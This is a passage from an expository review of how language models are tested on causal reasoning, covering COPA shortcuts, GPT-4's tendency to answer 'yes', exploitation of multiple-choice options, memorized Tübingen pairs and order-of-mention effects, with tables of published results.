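If a model knew the answer to every COPA item that contained a cue linking the premise to the right option, and guessed on the rest, a score of 78% would mean that about 56% of the items had such a cue. The score has been described as showing that 78% of the items have one, but that is too high because half of the guesses would be right by chance.

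Scrambling also leaves much of the meaning intact. A person who saw "foot a dropped his on hammer he" could easily recognize the likely cause of a broken toe. The test shows that RoBERTa often didn't need word order, and therefore didn't need the grammar that indicates who did what to whom. It cannot show whether the model used bare association or causal knowledge attached to the individual words.

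The same team divided the test questions by whether most of their models could answer them with the options scrambled. They then trained RoBERTa on small numbers of intact items, presented as sentences with a gap to fill. After eight training items, it scored 83.0% on the questions that models could answer scrambled and 55.7% on the rest. After a hundred, it scored 87.9% and 54.2%. The gap was much smaller between the easy and hard questions identified in 2019, which were divided by whether the options alone contained cues to the answer. After a hundred items, RoBERTa scored 84.6% on the easy questions and 80.0% on the hard ones.

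The way the questions were selected exaggerates the drop to near chance. The second group has only about 90 questions, chosen because versions of the same model had failed on them. Some of those questions are probably just hard for RoBERTa in any form.

### Options that answer the opposite question

A fairer test of whether a model relies on association alone offers two options that are both strongly associated with the premise. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, did this by giving each premise in COPA's test set both a cause and an effect as its options. For "The accident was my fault", the effect is "I felt guilty" and the cause is "I was absent-minded." The resulting set, BCOPA-CE, has 1,000 items, with each premise and its options appearing once with a question about the cause and once with a question about the effect. Any method that ignores which one the question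 asks for will choose the same option both times and score exactly 50%.

| Model | COPA test | BCOPA-CE | BCOPA-CE after training on Balanced COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT | 88.0% | 80.5% | 71.4% |
| DeBERTa | 91.6% | 72.3% | 69.8% |

BERT was barely better than a method that ignores the question. The three later models used the question, but scored 7 to 19 points lower than on the ordinary test. Balanced training made all four slightly or substantially worse. Han and Wang suggest this is because each pair of options appears twice in Balanced COPA, which may strengthen the tendency to match by topic. In a check with nine volunteers, by contrast, the majority answer was right for 99% of the items with the original question and all those with the reversed one.

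Two of their other experiments suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In one, they added the premise itself as a third option, which must be wrong because nothing causes itself. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, against 59.3% when the third option was a random sentence, and DeBERTa's fell from 90.8% to 77.9%. No model had seen a copy of the premise as an option in training, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than a settled preference for similar sentences.

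In one experiment, Han and Wang hid whether an item asked for a cause or an effect by putting the premise and option in random order. They calculated that the accuracy of a model that paid proper attention to the question should fall halfway to chance, to about 60% for BERT. BERT's accuracy fell only from 69.5% to 69.0%. But a careful person who was asked for the effect of breaking a toe, and could choose only between dropping a hammer on the foot and getting a hole in a sock, might also choose the hammer and assume the question had a misprint.

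Han and Wang also made a small change to training, adding a penalty whenever a model strongly preferred one option after cause and effect had swapped places. BERT's score on BCOPA-CE rose from 51.5% to 64.1% and DeBERTa's from 72.3% to 86.3%, while their scores on the ordinary test rose slightly. These models could therefore learn, at least in part, to use the direction of the question, which ordinary COPA items had seldom required.

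### Near-perfect scores

The versions of BERT and RoBERTa in these experiments had about 350 million parameters and learned the task from a few hundred COPA items. Roemmele and Gordon tested eleven newer models, giving each only four worked examples in the prompt. The best, Llama 2 70B, has 70 billion parameters and answered 488 of the 500 questions correctly (97.6%). The largest, BLOOM-176B, scored 57.6%, so size alone did not determine accuracy.

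Llama 2 70B made only twelve errors, too few for a comparison of easy and hard questions to show much. It also scored higher than the crude shortcuts, which reached about 60% by training on the options alone, about 71% by counting words and 78% with scrambled options. But a larger model could do better with the same kinds of information, because it has learned far richer associations than a table of word pairs. It may also have stored the relevant causal knowledge, or seen the questions before. COPA's test set is online, and Roemmele and Gordon say they cannot be sure that developers kept it out of the training data.

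They also had the models write new items in COPA's style, which takes more than choosing between two sentences. Llama 2 70B chose correctly almost every time, but human raters judged only 46% of a sample of its items valid, compared with 10% for the small model BLOOM-7B. A typical invalid item, from the smaller Llama 2 7B, starts with people opening an envelope and gives finding $1,000 inside as the more plausible result and finding nothing as the less plausible one. Across the eleven models, those with higher COPA scores generally wrote more valid items (rank correlation 0.87). This is some evidence that a COPA score tracks a broader ability, although better models are also better at writing in general and at following a format.

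## What the listed options give away

COPA always shows a model two ready-made answers side by side. Showing them one at a time is one way to find out how much this helps. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this with four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4, by turning each two-option question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each option.

In one e-CARE item, a man fell unconscious and the model must choose the cause. The options are that an assailant struck him in the head and that the assailant took his wallet. In the yes-or-no version, the model reads "The man fell unconscious" with one of the options and must decide whether one event caused the other. The expected answer is yes for the blow and no for the wallet.

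GPT-4 answered 98.1% of COPA's questions correctly when it could choose between the options, but only 68.2% of the yes-or-no questions made by asking about each option separately. It said yes to 97.9% of the right options and 61.5% of the wrong ones. These rates add up to more than 159%, so it must have accepted both options in at least about 59% of the questions. On e-CARE, the same change lowered its score from 84.5% to 71.2%.

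| Model | COPA, two options | COPA, yes or no | Said yes to right options | Said yes to wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 94.4% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 7.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93.2% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.3% | 69.7% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 98.1% | 68.2% | 97.9% | 61.5% |

The two formats rank the four models in opposite orders. Gao and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations, which let the models choose between options, wrongly suggested that ChatGPT was good at causal reasoning. They considered yes-or-no questions more reliable. But a yes-or-no score depends partly on how readily a model says yes, not only on how well it can tell causes from other events.

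### A tendency to answer "yes"

GPT-4 was just as prone to answer yes about pairs of events in news reports, like the suspension and the injury at the food plant. Gao and colleagues tested it on three collections of such pairs. It recognized 92% to 97% of the causal pairs, but it also labeled 59% to 66% of the non-causal pairs causal. In Causal-TimeBank, where only about 4% of the pairs are causal, only 6% of the pairs that GPT-4 labeled causal were.

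They suggest that the main reason may be a reporting bias in the text from which language models learn. Writers often say that one event led to another, using phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore", but they rarely say that two events were unrelated. A newspaper may report that ice on the road caused a crash, but it won't add that the colour of the car did not. A model trained on such text sees many causal pairs and very few pairs described as unrelated.

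This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be complete. OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by training text-davinci-002 further, and made GPT-3.5 Turbo from text-davinci-003 in the same way, so all three started from the same body of text. Yet text-davinci-002 accepted 18.5% of e-CARE's right options and 4.8% of the wrong ones, so it erred mostly by rejecting right options. Text-davinci-003 accepted 41.0% and 13.6% respectively, and GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 75.5% and 33.1%.

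Gao and colleagues suspect that the later training contributed, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. They tried such training on a smaller model, FLAN-T5-Large. The model correctly rejected 18.6% of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine, one of the three collections, before the training and 1.5% afterwards.

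Some later models have the same tendency. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, measure it by subtracting a model's accuracy on non-causal pairs from its accuracy on causal pairs. A model with the same error rate on both kinds of pair scores zero. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 scored 53 points, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B both scored about 60.

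Other models lean the opposite way. *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B did better on non-causal pairs than on causal ones in every kind of text tested. GPT-4.1 nano did better on non-causal pairs by 41.5 points in texts of under 300 words, but better on causal pairs by 8.7 points in texts of 600 to 1,000 words. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) uses the term "causal neglect" for a model's refusal to infer a cause despite sufficient evidence, and suggests that training models to follow instructions may make them more cautious.

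### Why a choice between two options hides the tendency

A model that answered yes for every pair of events would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions, but it could still score 100% on COPA if it always rated the right option slightly more causal than the wrong one. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives a way to calculate how much a tendency to answer yes lowers a model's score.

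The theory assumes that a model attaches a number to each pair of events, like the score s(q, a) in the section on what a correct choice can prove, and says yes when the number is above some cut-off c. For wrong options, the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For right options, they follow a bell curve of the same width with mean d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better the model can tell right options from wrong ones, so d′ is called its sensitivity. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

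share of right options accepted = Φ(d′ − c)

share of wrong options accepted = Φ(−c)

GPT-4 accepted 61.5% of COPA's wrong options, which puts its cut-off, c, at −0.29, below the average wrong option. It accepted 97.9% of the right options, so d′ − c is 2.03 and its sensitivity, d′, is about 1.74. With the same sensitivity and a cut-off of 0.87, halfway between the averages for wrong and right options, it would have answered 81% of the yes-or-no questions correctly instead of 68%.

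A model that chooses between two options needs no cut-off, because it simply picks the option with the higher number. If the two numbers vary independently, the difference between them has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the model picks the right option with this probability:

Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(1.23) ≈ 89%

GPT-4 actually scored 98.1%. The poorly placed cut-off accounts for about 13 of the 30 points between its two scores. Another 8 come from having two options to compare, since the model can be unsure about one and still answer correctly by recognizing the other. Gao and colleagues give this as their main explanation for the gap between the formats. The remaining 9 points need some other explanation.

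Repeating the calculation for each model, using the published percentages, gives these results:

| Model | Sensitivity (d′) | Yes or no, with the best cut-off | Two options, predicted | Two options, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 1.57 | 78% | 87% | 94.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.78 | 81% | 90% | 93.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.62 | 79% | 87% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.74 | 81% | 89% | 98.1% |

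The four models were about equally sensitive. Their yes-or-no scores ranged from 68% to 81%, mostly because some models answered yes more readily than others. On e-CARE, GPT-4's sensitivity was lower, at 1.22. The two-option score predicted from that sensitivity is 80.5%, four points below the actual 84.5%.

The wording of a question can also move the cut-off. When Gao and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about "one-step" causal relationships in EventStoryLine, its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.4% on causal pairs and rose from 67.7% to 91.7% on non-causal ones. Its sensitivity hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.24. When they asked instead whether one event would "lead to" the other, its accuracy was 88.3% on causal pairs and 46.5% on non-causal ones, a sensitivity of 1.10.

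The models may have done even better with two options than the theory predicts because the numbers for the two options don't vary independently. Some premises, such as an accident, may make almost any other event look like a cause, and comparing two options for the same premise would cancel out this effect. A correlation of about 0.65 between the two numbers would be enough to explain GPT-4's 98.1%. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 saw COPA's questions in their original two-option form during training.

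Another possible reason is that some answers marked as errors on the yes-or-no questions were not wrong. COPA asks only which option "more plausibly" has a causal relation with the premise, as Gordon puts it, but Gao and colleagues counted every yes to a wrong option as a mistake. Their question also asked whether there was a causal relationship without saying which event had to be the cause.

This makes some of the expected answers doubtful. An assailant might well take a man's wallet because the man is unconscious, which would make the two events causally related. In COPA's ladder question, the wrong option is that the man climbed the ladder. He could not have lost his balance on the ladder without climbing it, so a careful person might call these events causally related too. Finding out how many of GPT-4's errors are of this kind would require asking people the same yes-or-no questions.

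This objection applies less to the event-pair results, because the annotators judged whether each pair was causal, not which of two options was more plausible. Those results support the conclusion that GPT-4 too often judged events to be causally related. The COPA results support only the narrower conclusion that a model can choose almost perfectly between two options without having a usable standard for what counts as a cause.

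### With and without the options

A yes-or-no question still supplies the possible cause. A stricter comparison removes the options, which is difficult for COPA because an effect such as a broken toe has many possible causes. Gao and colleagues tried some open-ended prompts on the event-pair task, with poor results. The most thorough comparison uses other subjects, where answers are easier to check.

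Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 language models questions from 15 benchmarks. Eleven of these were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The others reason in writing only when a prompt tells them to. The team presented the questions in five ways:

| Format | What the model sees |
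|---|---|
| Options only | The list of options, without the question |
| Question and options | Both together, so that it can reason about the options |
| Question only | No options, so it has to produce the answer itself |
| Question first, options later | The question alone while it reasons, then the options, from which it picks one immediately |
| "None of the above" | A list in which "No other option is correct" has replaced one of the options |

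Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher with the question and options together than with the question alone. To separate this gain from lucky guesses, the team defined a quantity called exploitation. If k is the number of options, A_MC the accuracy with options and A_FT the accuracy without them, then:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Rearranging the formula makes its meaning clearer:

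E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The part in square brackets is the score of a model that answers every question it can solve without help and guesses at random on the others. E is how much the tested model scores above that.

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 670 problems in two forms. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% when it chose from four options. When it had to write a program to calculate the answer, it came within 20% of the correct value on 61.9% of the problems. Random guesses on the other 38.1% would add 9.5 points, for a total of 71.4%. Exploitation therefore accounts for the remaining 23.1 points.

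Ran and colleagues instead correct for guessing by lowering the multiple-choice score, which makes the gap for the same model 31 points. For the six models they compared, the gap was between 20 and 39 points, and still between 12 and 27 after they removed problems with faulty official answers. They caution that weaker models may have lost points by failing to write a working program.

A model can exploit the options without a trick, for example by calculating a slightly wrong number and then choosing the nearest option. Ran and colleagues found responses in which models did this, some of which included a remark that the calculated result was not on the list. Raman and colleagues found that choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The models could also test each option against the question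 or eliminate options that could not be right.

The measure also depends on how strictly a grader marks the open answers. Raman and colleagues marked a number as wrong if it included incorrect extra digits, which lowers A_FT and so raises E. E is also limited when a model does well without options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without them, and guessing at random among four options on the questions it missed would raise that to 83%, so its E could not have exceeded 17 points even with a perfect multiple-choice score.

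When models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to pick one immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their scores without options. The extra points on multiple choice came mainly from reasoning with the options in view.

### "None of the above"

Elimination works only if the right answer is on the list. Raman and colleagues therefore replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". With four options, this replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. Most models lost 2 to 15 points.

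Results for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 suggest that the new option rarely attracted models when it was wrong. When the right answer was still on the list, this model wrongly chose the new option in only 6% of cases. When the right answer was missing, it chose the new option in only 58% of cases and a wrong answer in the other 42%, although a model that had worked out the right answer beforehand should have noticed that it was not there.

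When reasoning models saw no question, they chose the option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often treated the item as a trick question.

The conference-page summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the mistake it made. Designers of some causal benchmarks write each wrong option to represent a particular error, such as mistaking an effect for a cause. A model that picks one of these options may have made a different mistake and then chosen the option that looked least bad.

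The 15 benchmarks cover school science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and economics. None tests causal reasoning as such, so applying the results to COPA or e-CARE is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a model can eliminate options and check them against the question in any subject. But the size of the effect could be quite different. A model can check a number by putting it back into an equation, whereas checking whether a dropped hammer could break a toe already takes some causal knowledge. Researchers also can't calculate E for COPA in the same way, because an open question about the broken toe has no single correct answer to compare responses with.

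### Answers from the options alone

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues had shown that a trained RoBERTa could score almost 60% on COPA without the premises, which they attributed to telltale words. Raman and colleagues gave their models no such training, but most still beat random guessing from the options alone. Every reasoning model did so by a wider margin than any non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge that asks which of two ways of doing something is better. PIQA is among the benchmarks in the study most similar in form to COPA.

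Using more and harder wrong options only partly prevented models from guessing answers without seeing the questions. Most models were worse at this on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, than on MMLU, an easier test with four. But without the questions, reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for chance, than other models did on MMLU.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that scoring above chance from the options alone does not prove a defect in the model or the test. They gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote while answering ARC items this way, and sorted the strategies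 into types.

Some strategies were shallow. One model preferred the answer 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. Another hidden question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

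More often, the models used knowledge the test was supposed to measure. They rejected options that were false whatever the question was, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass, or they guessed the missing question and then answered it. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues point out that students with partial knowledge do much the same in exams.

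The evidence has two weak points. A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, although these explanations passed several checks, and GPT-5 could tell from them which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time. The team also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word.

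Scoring above chance from the options alone does not show that a model cannot reason. Someone who sees only the sock and hammer options from COPA's toe question could reasonably guess that the missing sentence reports an injury and choose the hammer. That guess takes causal knowledge and some skill. But they have not worked out why the man broke his toe, because they never learned that he did. Their correct answer is evidence of a different ability from the one COPA is supposed to measure. This strategy would fail on Balanced COPA, which also pairs the same two options with a premise that makes the sock correct.

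Removing the items that one model can answer without the question does not reliably stop other models from doing the same. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Without seeing the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct option 38.3% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. Ovcharov then showed Haiku each item's options in eight random orders and removed the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the selection, scored 51.5%.

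Ovcharov also shows why a raw score from the options alone can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and A is the right answer slightly more often than the other letters. Its letter preferences alone would earn 28.7%. GPT-5.6's letter preferences would earn 25.0%, so it must have recognized something in the content of the options. Searching legislation for the exact wording of each option did worse than random guessing, so the models were probably not just recognizing quotations from the law. Ovcharov suggests that they recognized which options sounded like real law.

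The same method found no advantage from the options in another set of legal questions. Those options are short references to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", and mean nothing without it. COPA and e-CARE are more like the Ukrainian exam, because their options are complete sentences about events, and a model can judge how ordinary or serious each event is without reading the premise. The answers "cause" and "effect", or "yes" and "no", offer no such clues, but a model can still favour one of them by default, as GPT-4 did when it kept answering yes.

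## Questions that allow only "cause" or "effect"

A direction question asks, for example, whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. Both answers contain the same words, so a model can't infer the direction from their style or subject matter. It can't use PMI either, because PMI ignores order and gives both the same score.

The usual source of these questions, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, began as a test for statistical methods. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) gathered 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets and gave each method the measurements without the variable names. For one pair, a method received the altitude and mean temperature of many weather stations as two unlabeled columns and had to decide which was the cause. One of the best methods was right about 63% of the time, plus or minus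 10 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The collection has since grown to 108 pairs, and *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports about 70% accuracy for a newer method on a subset of them.

Language models usually get the names of the variables but not their measurements. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that this replaces a problem about data with one about concepts.

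### Relations that neither answer covers

Mooij and colleagues describe six ways two variables can be related, but simplify the task by assuming that either X causes Y or Y causes X. The other four are easy to find in everyday life.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| A common cause | Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, probably because larger countries have more of both |
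| No relation | Whether a car's battery is empty and whether its starter motor is broken |
| Feedback | Warming melts sea ice, and the loss of ice, which reflects sunlight, causes more warming |
| Selection | Among cars that a mechanic sees because they won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have a broken starter |

The last row is the collider pattern again, with the car's failure to start in place of the sum of two dice.

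Direction questions also leave out the answer "cannot be determined". According to *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), human experts often report that several causal graphs fit the evidence, whereas language models tend to present a single "best" graph. Two-answer questions cannot reveal this tendency, because correctly answering that the evidence is insufficient scores no better than picking the wrong direction.

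Some prompts add a third option, such as "There is no causal relationship" in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025). A model could choose it for storks and births, which are strongly correlated, but it would give the same answer for batteries and starters, which are unrelated. There is still no option for feedback or uncertainty.

The missing options include the ones researchers need most often. Mooij and colleagues note that in epidemiology and economics the direction is often known in advance, and the hard part is distinguishing a real effect from a common cause. In the drug example, nobody suspects that recovery led doctors to prescribe the drug, but severity affects both the prescription and recovery. A model that answered "the drug affects recovery" would score a point even if it had not considered severity.

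### One set of data, three causal models

Suppose researchers measure two variables, A and B, and rescale them so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between them is 0.8. At least three structural causal models produce exactly these data:

- A causes B. A is standard normal, and B = 0.8 × A + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.
- B causes A. B is standard normal, and A = 0.8 × B + noise, again with variance 0.36.
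- A hidden common cause Z, also standard normal, produces both. A and B each equal 0.894 × Z plus their own noise, with variance 0.2.

The noise is normal and independent of everything else. In the first model, the variance of B is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1 and its correlation with A is 0.8. In the third, each variance is 0.894² + 0.2 = 1, and the shared Z gives a correlation of 0.894² = 0.8. Means, variances and the correlation completely describe two jointly normal variables, so no sample of A and B, however large, can distinguish the models.

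The models differ in what happens when someone intervenes.

| Model | Average B when A is observed to be 1 | Average B when someone sets A to 1 | Average A when someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B causes A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Common cause | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to 1 in the second model replaces the rule that produces A and leaves B unchanged. A model with both a common cause and a direct effect of A on B can also match the data, and that effect could be 0.5 or even negative.

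Data are sometimes more informative about causal direction than in the example. The method that scored 63% fits a curve that predicts Y from X and checks whether the prediction errors are independent of X. It then does the same in the other direction and chooses the direction in which the errors depend less on the input. If the true relation is curved and the noise is added to it, the errors are usually independent of the input only in the true direction. In the example, the relation is linear and the data are normally distributed, so the errors are independent of the input in both directions.

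A question that gives only the names of two variables supplies no data, so a model that answers it correctly must be using causal knowledge from its training. Zečević and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. Anyone can learn the causal direction from Wikipedia, which is part of the text on which models train. They use this to explain how such models can seem to escape the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that observations alone generally do not settle questions about interventions. Text is a kind of observation, but much of it reports what people have already learned about causes. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model gives a right causal answer only where its training text contained that fact. They do not prove this, and they say that a proof would be very hard.

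Someone can know enough to answer a question without having stored the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may answer the altitude question by an "intuitive" experiment, imagining what would happen to the temperature if the altitude increased. A model might do something comparable, but its choice between two directions would look the same if it had only recalled a stored answer.

### The 97% result and the memorized pairs

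*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a 2023 study by Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan, reported the best-known result on this task, 97% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs. Gao and colleagues describe it as 97% on 583 pairs, a total that includes the study's pairs from a neuropathic pain dataset. They object that the study asked the model only which way causation ran in each pair, not whether there was a causal link. The test therefore would not penalize a model for reporting causal links that don't exist, as GPT-4 tended to do in Gao and colleagues' own yes-or-no tests.

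Yang and colleagues report that experiments in the same study showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized all or a large portion of the Tübingen pairs. Memorization could therefore account for much, perhaps all, of the 97%. Yang and colleagues add that the neuropathic pain dataset had been public since 2019, so models may have trained on that too.

Some of the official answers are doubtful. Zečević and colleagues quote a warning from the makers of the Tübingen pairs that "we do not guarantee that all provided ground truths are correct". In pair 85, one variable is the week of measurement, from 1 to 14, and the other is the protein content of cows' milk. Protein content cannot affect which week it is, so a model can find the expected answer by elimination, even if it would be odd to say that a week number causes anything.

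A stronger test of memorization is to ask a model for details that nobody could work out from the prompt. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tried this on causal graphs from a public repository, many of them in use since the 1990s. Given only the name of the graph "Asia", the model listed its variables with an F1 score of 0.75, though nothing in the name reveals that the graph is about lung disease. F1 is 1 when a model lists exactly the right items and falls when it leaves some out or adds false ones. When the prompt also listed the variables, the model reproduced every link in "Asia" and in two other small graphs.

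Listing the links is weaker evidence than listing the variables, because a model that knows about smoking and lung cancer could supply many links without having seen the graph. On larger graphs the scores for links were lower, between 0.36 and 0.49.

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs from scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. On the same two tests, with no further hints, the score was 0 for all four. The models must still have known some of the links, because a method that explored the Alzheimer's graph step by step, starting from one variable and asking what it affects, scored about 0.55, against 0.93 on "Asia". Memorization probably explains only part of this gap, because the new graph is also harder. Five experts drew it and disagreed considerably, and the final version kept the links that at least two of them had drawn.

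A model can answer a direction question correctly because the benchmark was in its training data or because it has causal knowledge. A model that has memorized "pair 1: altitude causes temperature" may fail on a new pair, while one that has read widely about weather should also know that altitude affects air pressure. The 97% may reflect any mixture of memorization and causal knowledge.

### Direct and indirect causes

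The question "Does A cause C?" has no clear answer when A affects C only through B. Yang and colleagues point out that "yes" is right because A does affect C, and "no" is right because the causal graph has no arrow from A to C. Everyday language often doesn't distinguish direct from indirect causes. For example, *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (2024) notes that people say a sedentary lifestyle causes type 2 diabetes, although the paper treats the effect as running entirely through obesity.

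Whether a cause is direct depends on which other variables are considered. Mooij and colleagues define X as a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while all the other variables considered stay fixed. If the only variables are smoking and respiratory disease, smoking is a direct cause. If lung damage is added, and smoking causes respiratory disease only through that damage, smoking is no longer a direct cause, even though its effects are the same.

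*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a perfect expert who answers one pair at a time can draw a wrong graph. In one example with five variables, the correct graph has four arrows: pollution and smoking cause cancer, and cancer causes shortness of breath and a positive X-ray. When asked only about pollution and shortness of breath, the expert correctly says that pollution is a cause. The same happens for pollution and the X-ray, and for smoking and each of these two effects. The expert ends up with eight arrows, four of them wrong because pollution and smoking cause these effects only through cancer.

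In general, the number of false arrows is the sum, over all variables, of the number of variables each one affects minus the number it affects directly:

false arrows = Σ (descendants − children)

For the cancer graph this is (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) + (2 − 2) = 4. The expert finds every true arrow, but only half of the arrows drawn are right, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. For a chain of five variables, the expert draws ten arrows when only four are true, and the F1 score falls to 0.57.

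A benchmark that marks each arrow separately would record these as ordinary errors, and a reader could not tell them from errors caused by ignorance. Marking arrows separately also hides contradictions. Suppose A causes B, B causes C and A causes C, and a model gets the first two right but says C causes A. It scores two out of three, even though its answers form a cycle, which the graph does not allow. Vashishtha and colleagues found that language models asked about one pair at a time often produce such cycles.

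A question that allows only "cause" or "effect" avoids the dispute over whether smoking causes respiratory disease directly, since smoking comes first either way. But a model can answer it correctly without knowing that lung damage comes in between. That knowledge matters for deciding whether treating the damage would prevent the disease.

Yang and colleagues suggest asking about A, B and C together. Vashishtha and colleagues ask about three variables at a time, tell the model to avoid causal cycles, and combine the answers by voting. They use only the causal order (which variables come before which), because a perfect expert always gets that right. With this method, small models such as Llama 3 8B produced more accurate orders than GPT-4 did answering pair by pair.

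### Inferring causes from the order of events

When a question comes with a passage of text, a model can also name whatever the passage mentions first as the cause, because writers usually mention causes before effects.

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested this with made-up events, which no model could have read about. They generated a causal graph of 100 events with names such as "event7" and trained Llama 2 7B further on statements about the order in which events happened. One version of the text always mentioned the earlier event first, and another always mentioned it second. The model then had to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation, for pairs in which X did cause Y.

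| Wording of the training text | Accuracy when the correct answer reads "X causes Y" | Accuracy when it reads "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two training texts have the same meaning, and so do the two versions of the answer. The model had learned only which name tends to come first. A researcher who had tested it with the wording in the upper left cell would have seen 92.59% and might have concluded that the model had inferred the causes, even though statements about timing cannot establish causes.

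Mixing the two wordings made the models rely less on position, even when only a tenth of the data was mixed. The models then treated "X happened before Y" as evidence that X caused Y, which is the *post hoc* fallacy. They correctly inferred that a later event had not caused an earlier one, but they had trouble inferring a cause from statements such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", and larger models did no better. These results come from one family of models, which learned the facts through further training instead of reading them in a prompt.

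In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used ordinary stories in the prompt. They began with chains of events, such as an art exhibition that led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. A language model turned these chains into about 2,500 short stories, told either in causal order or backwards, starting with the fundraiser and explaining what had made it possible. Three graduate students who had not seen the chains reconstructed them correctly from over 98% of a sample of 150 stories, so the backward stories were clear.

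GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about whether one event in the story caused another. GPT-4o's accuracy was very high when the story presented events in causal order and much lower when it presented them in reverse, particularly for long chains. The model often took the event mentioned earlier as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step, or showing it worked examples, made little difference.

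A further experiment tested whether models answered from the story or from memorized facts. The causal chains came from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from the web, and all the stories followed the causal order. In 100 stories, at least one link contradicted what was typical according to the model, as in a chain from streambank erosion to higher prices. Another 100 had no such conflict. A language model wrote the sentences for some stories, and others used sentences from the web.

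| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

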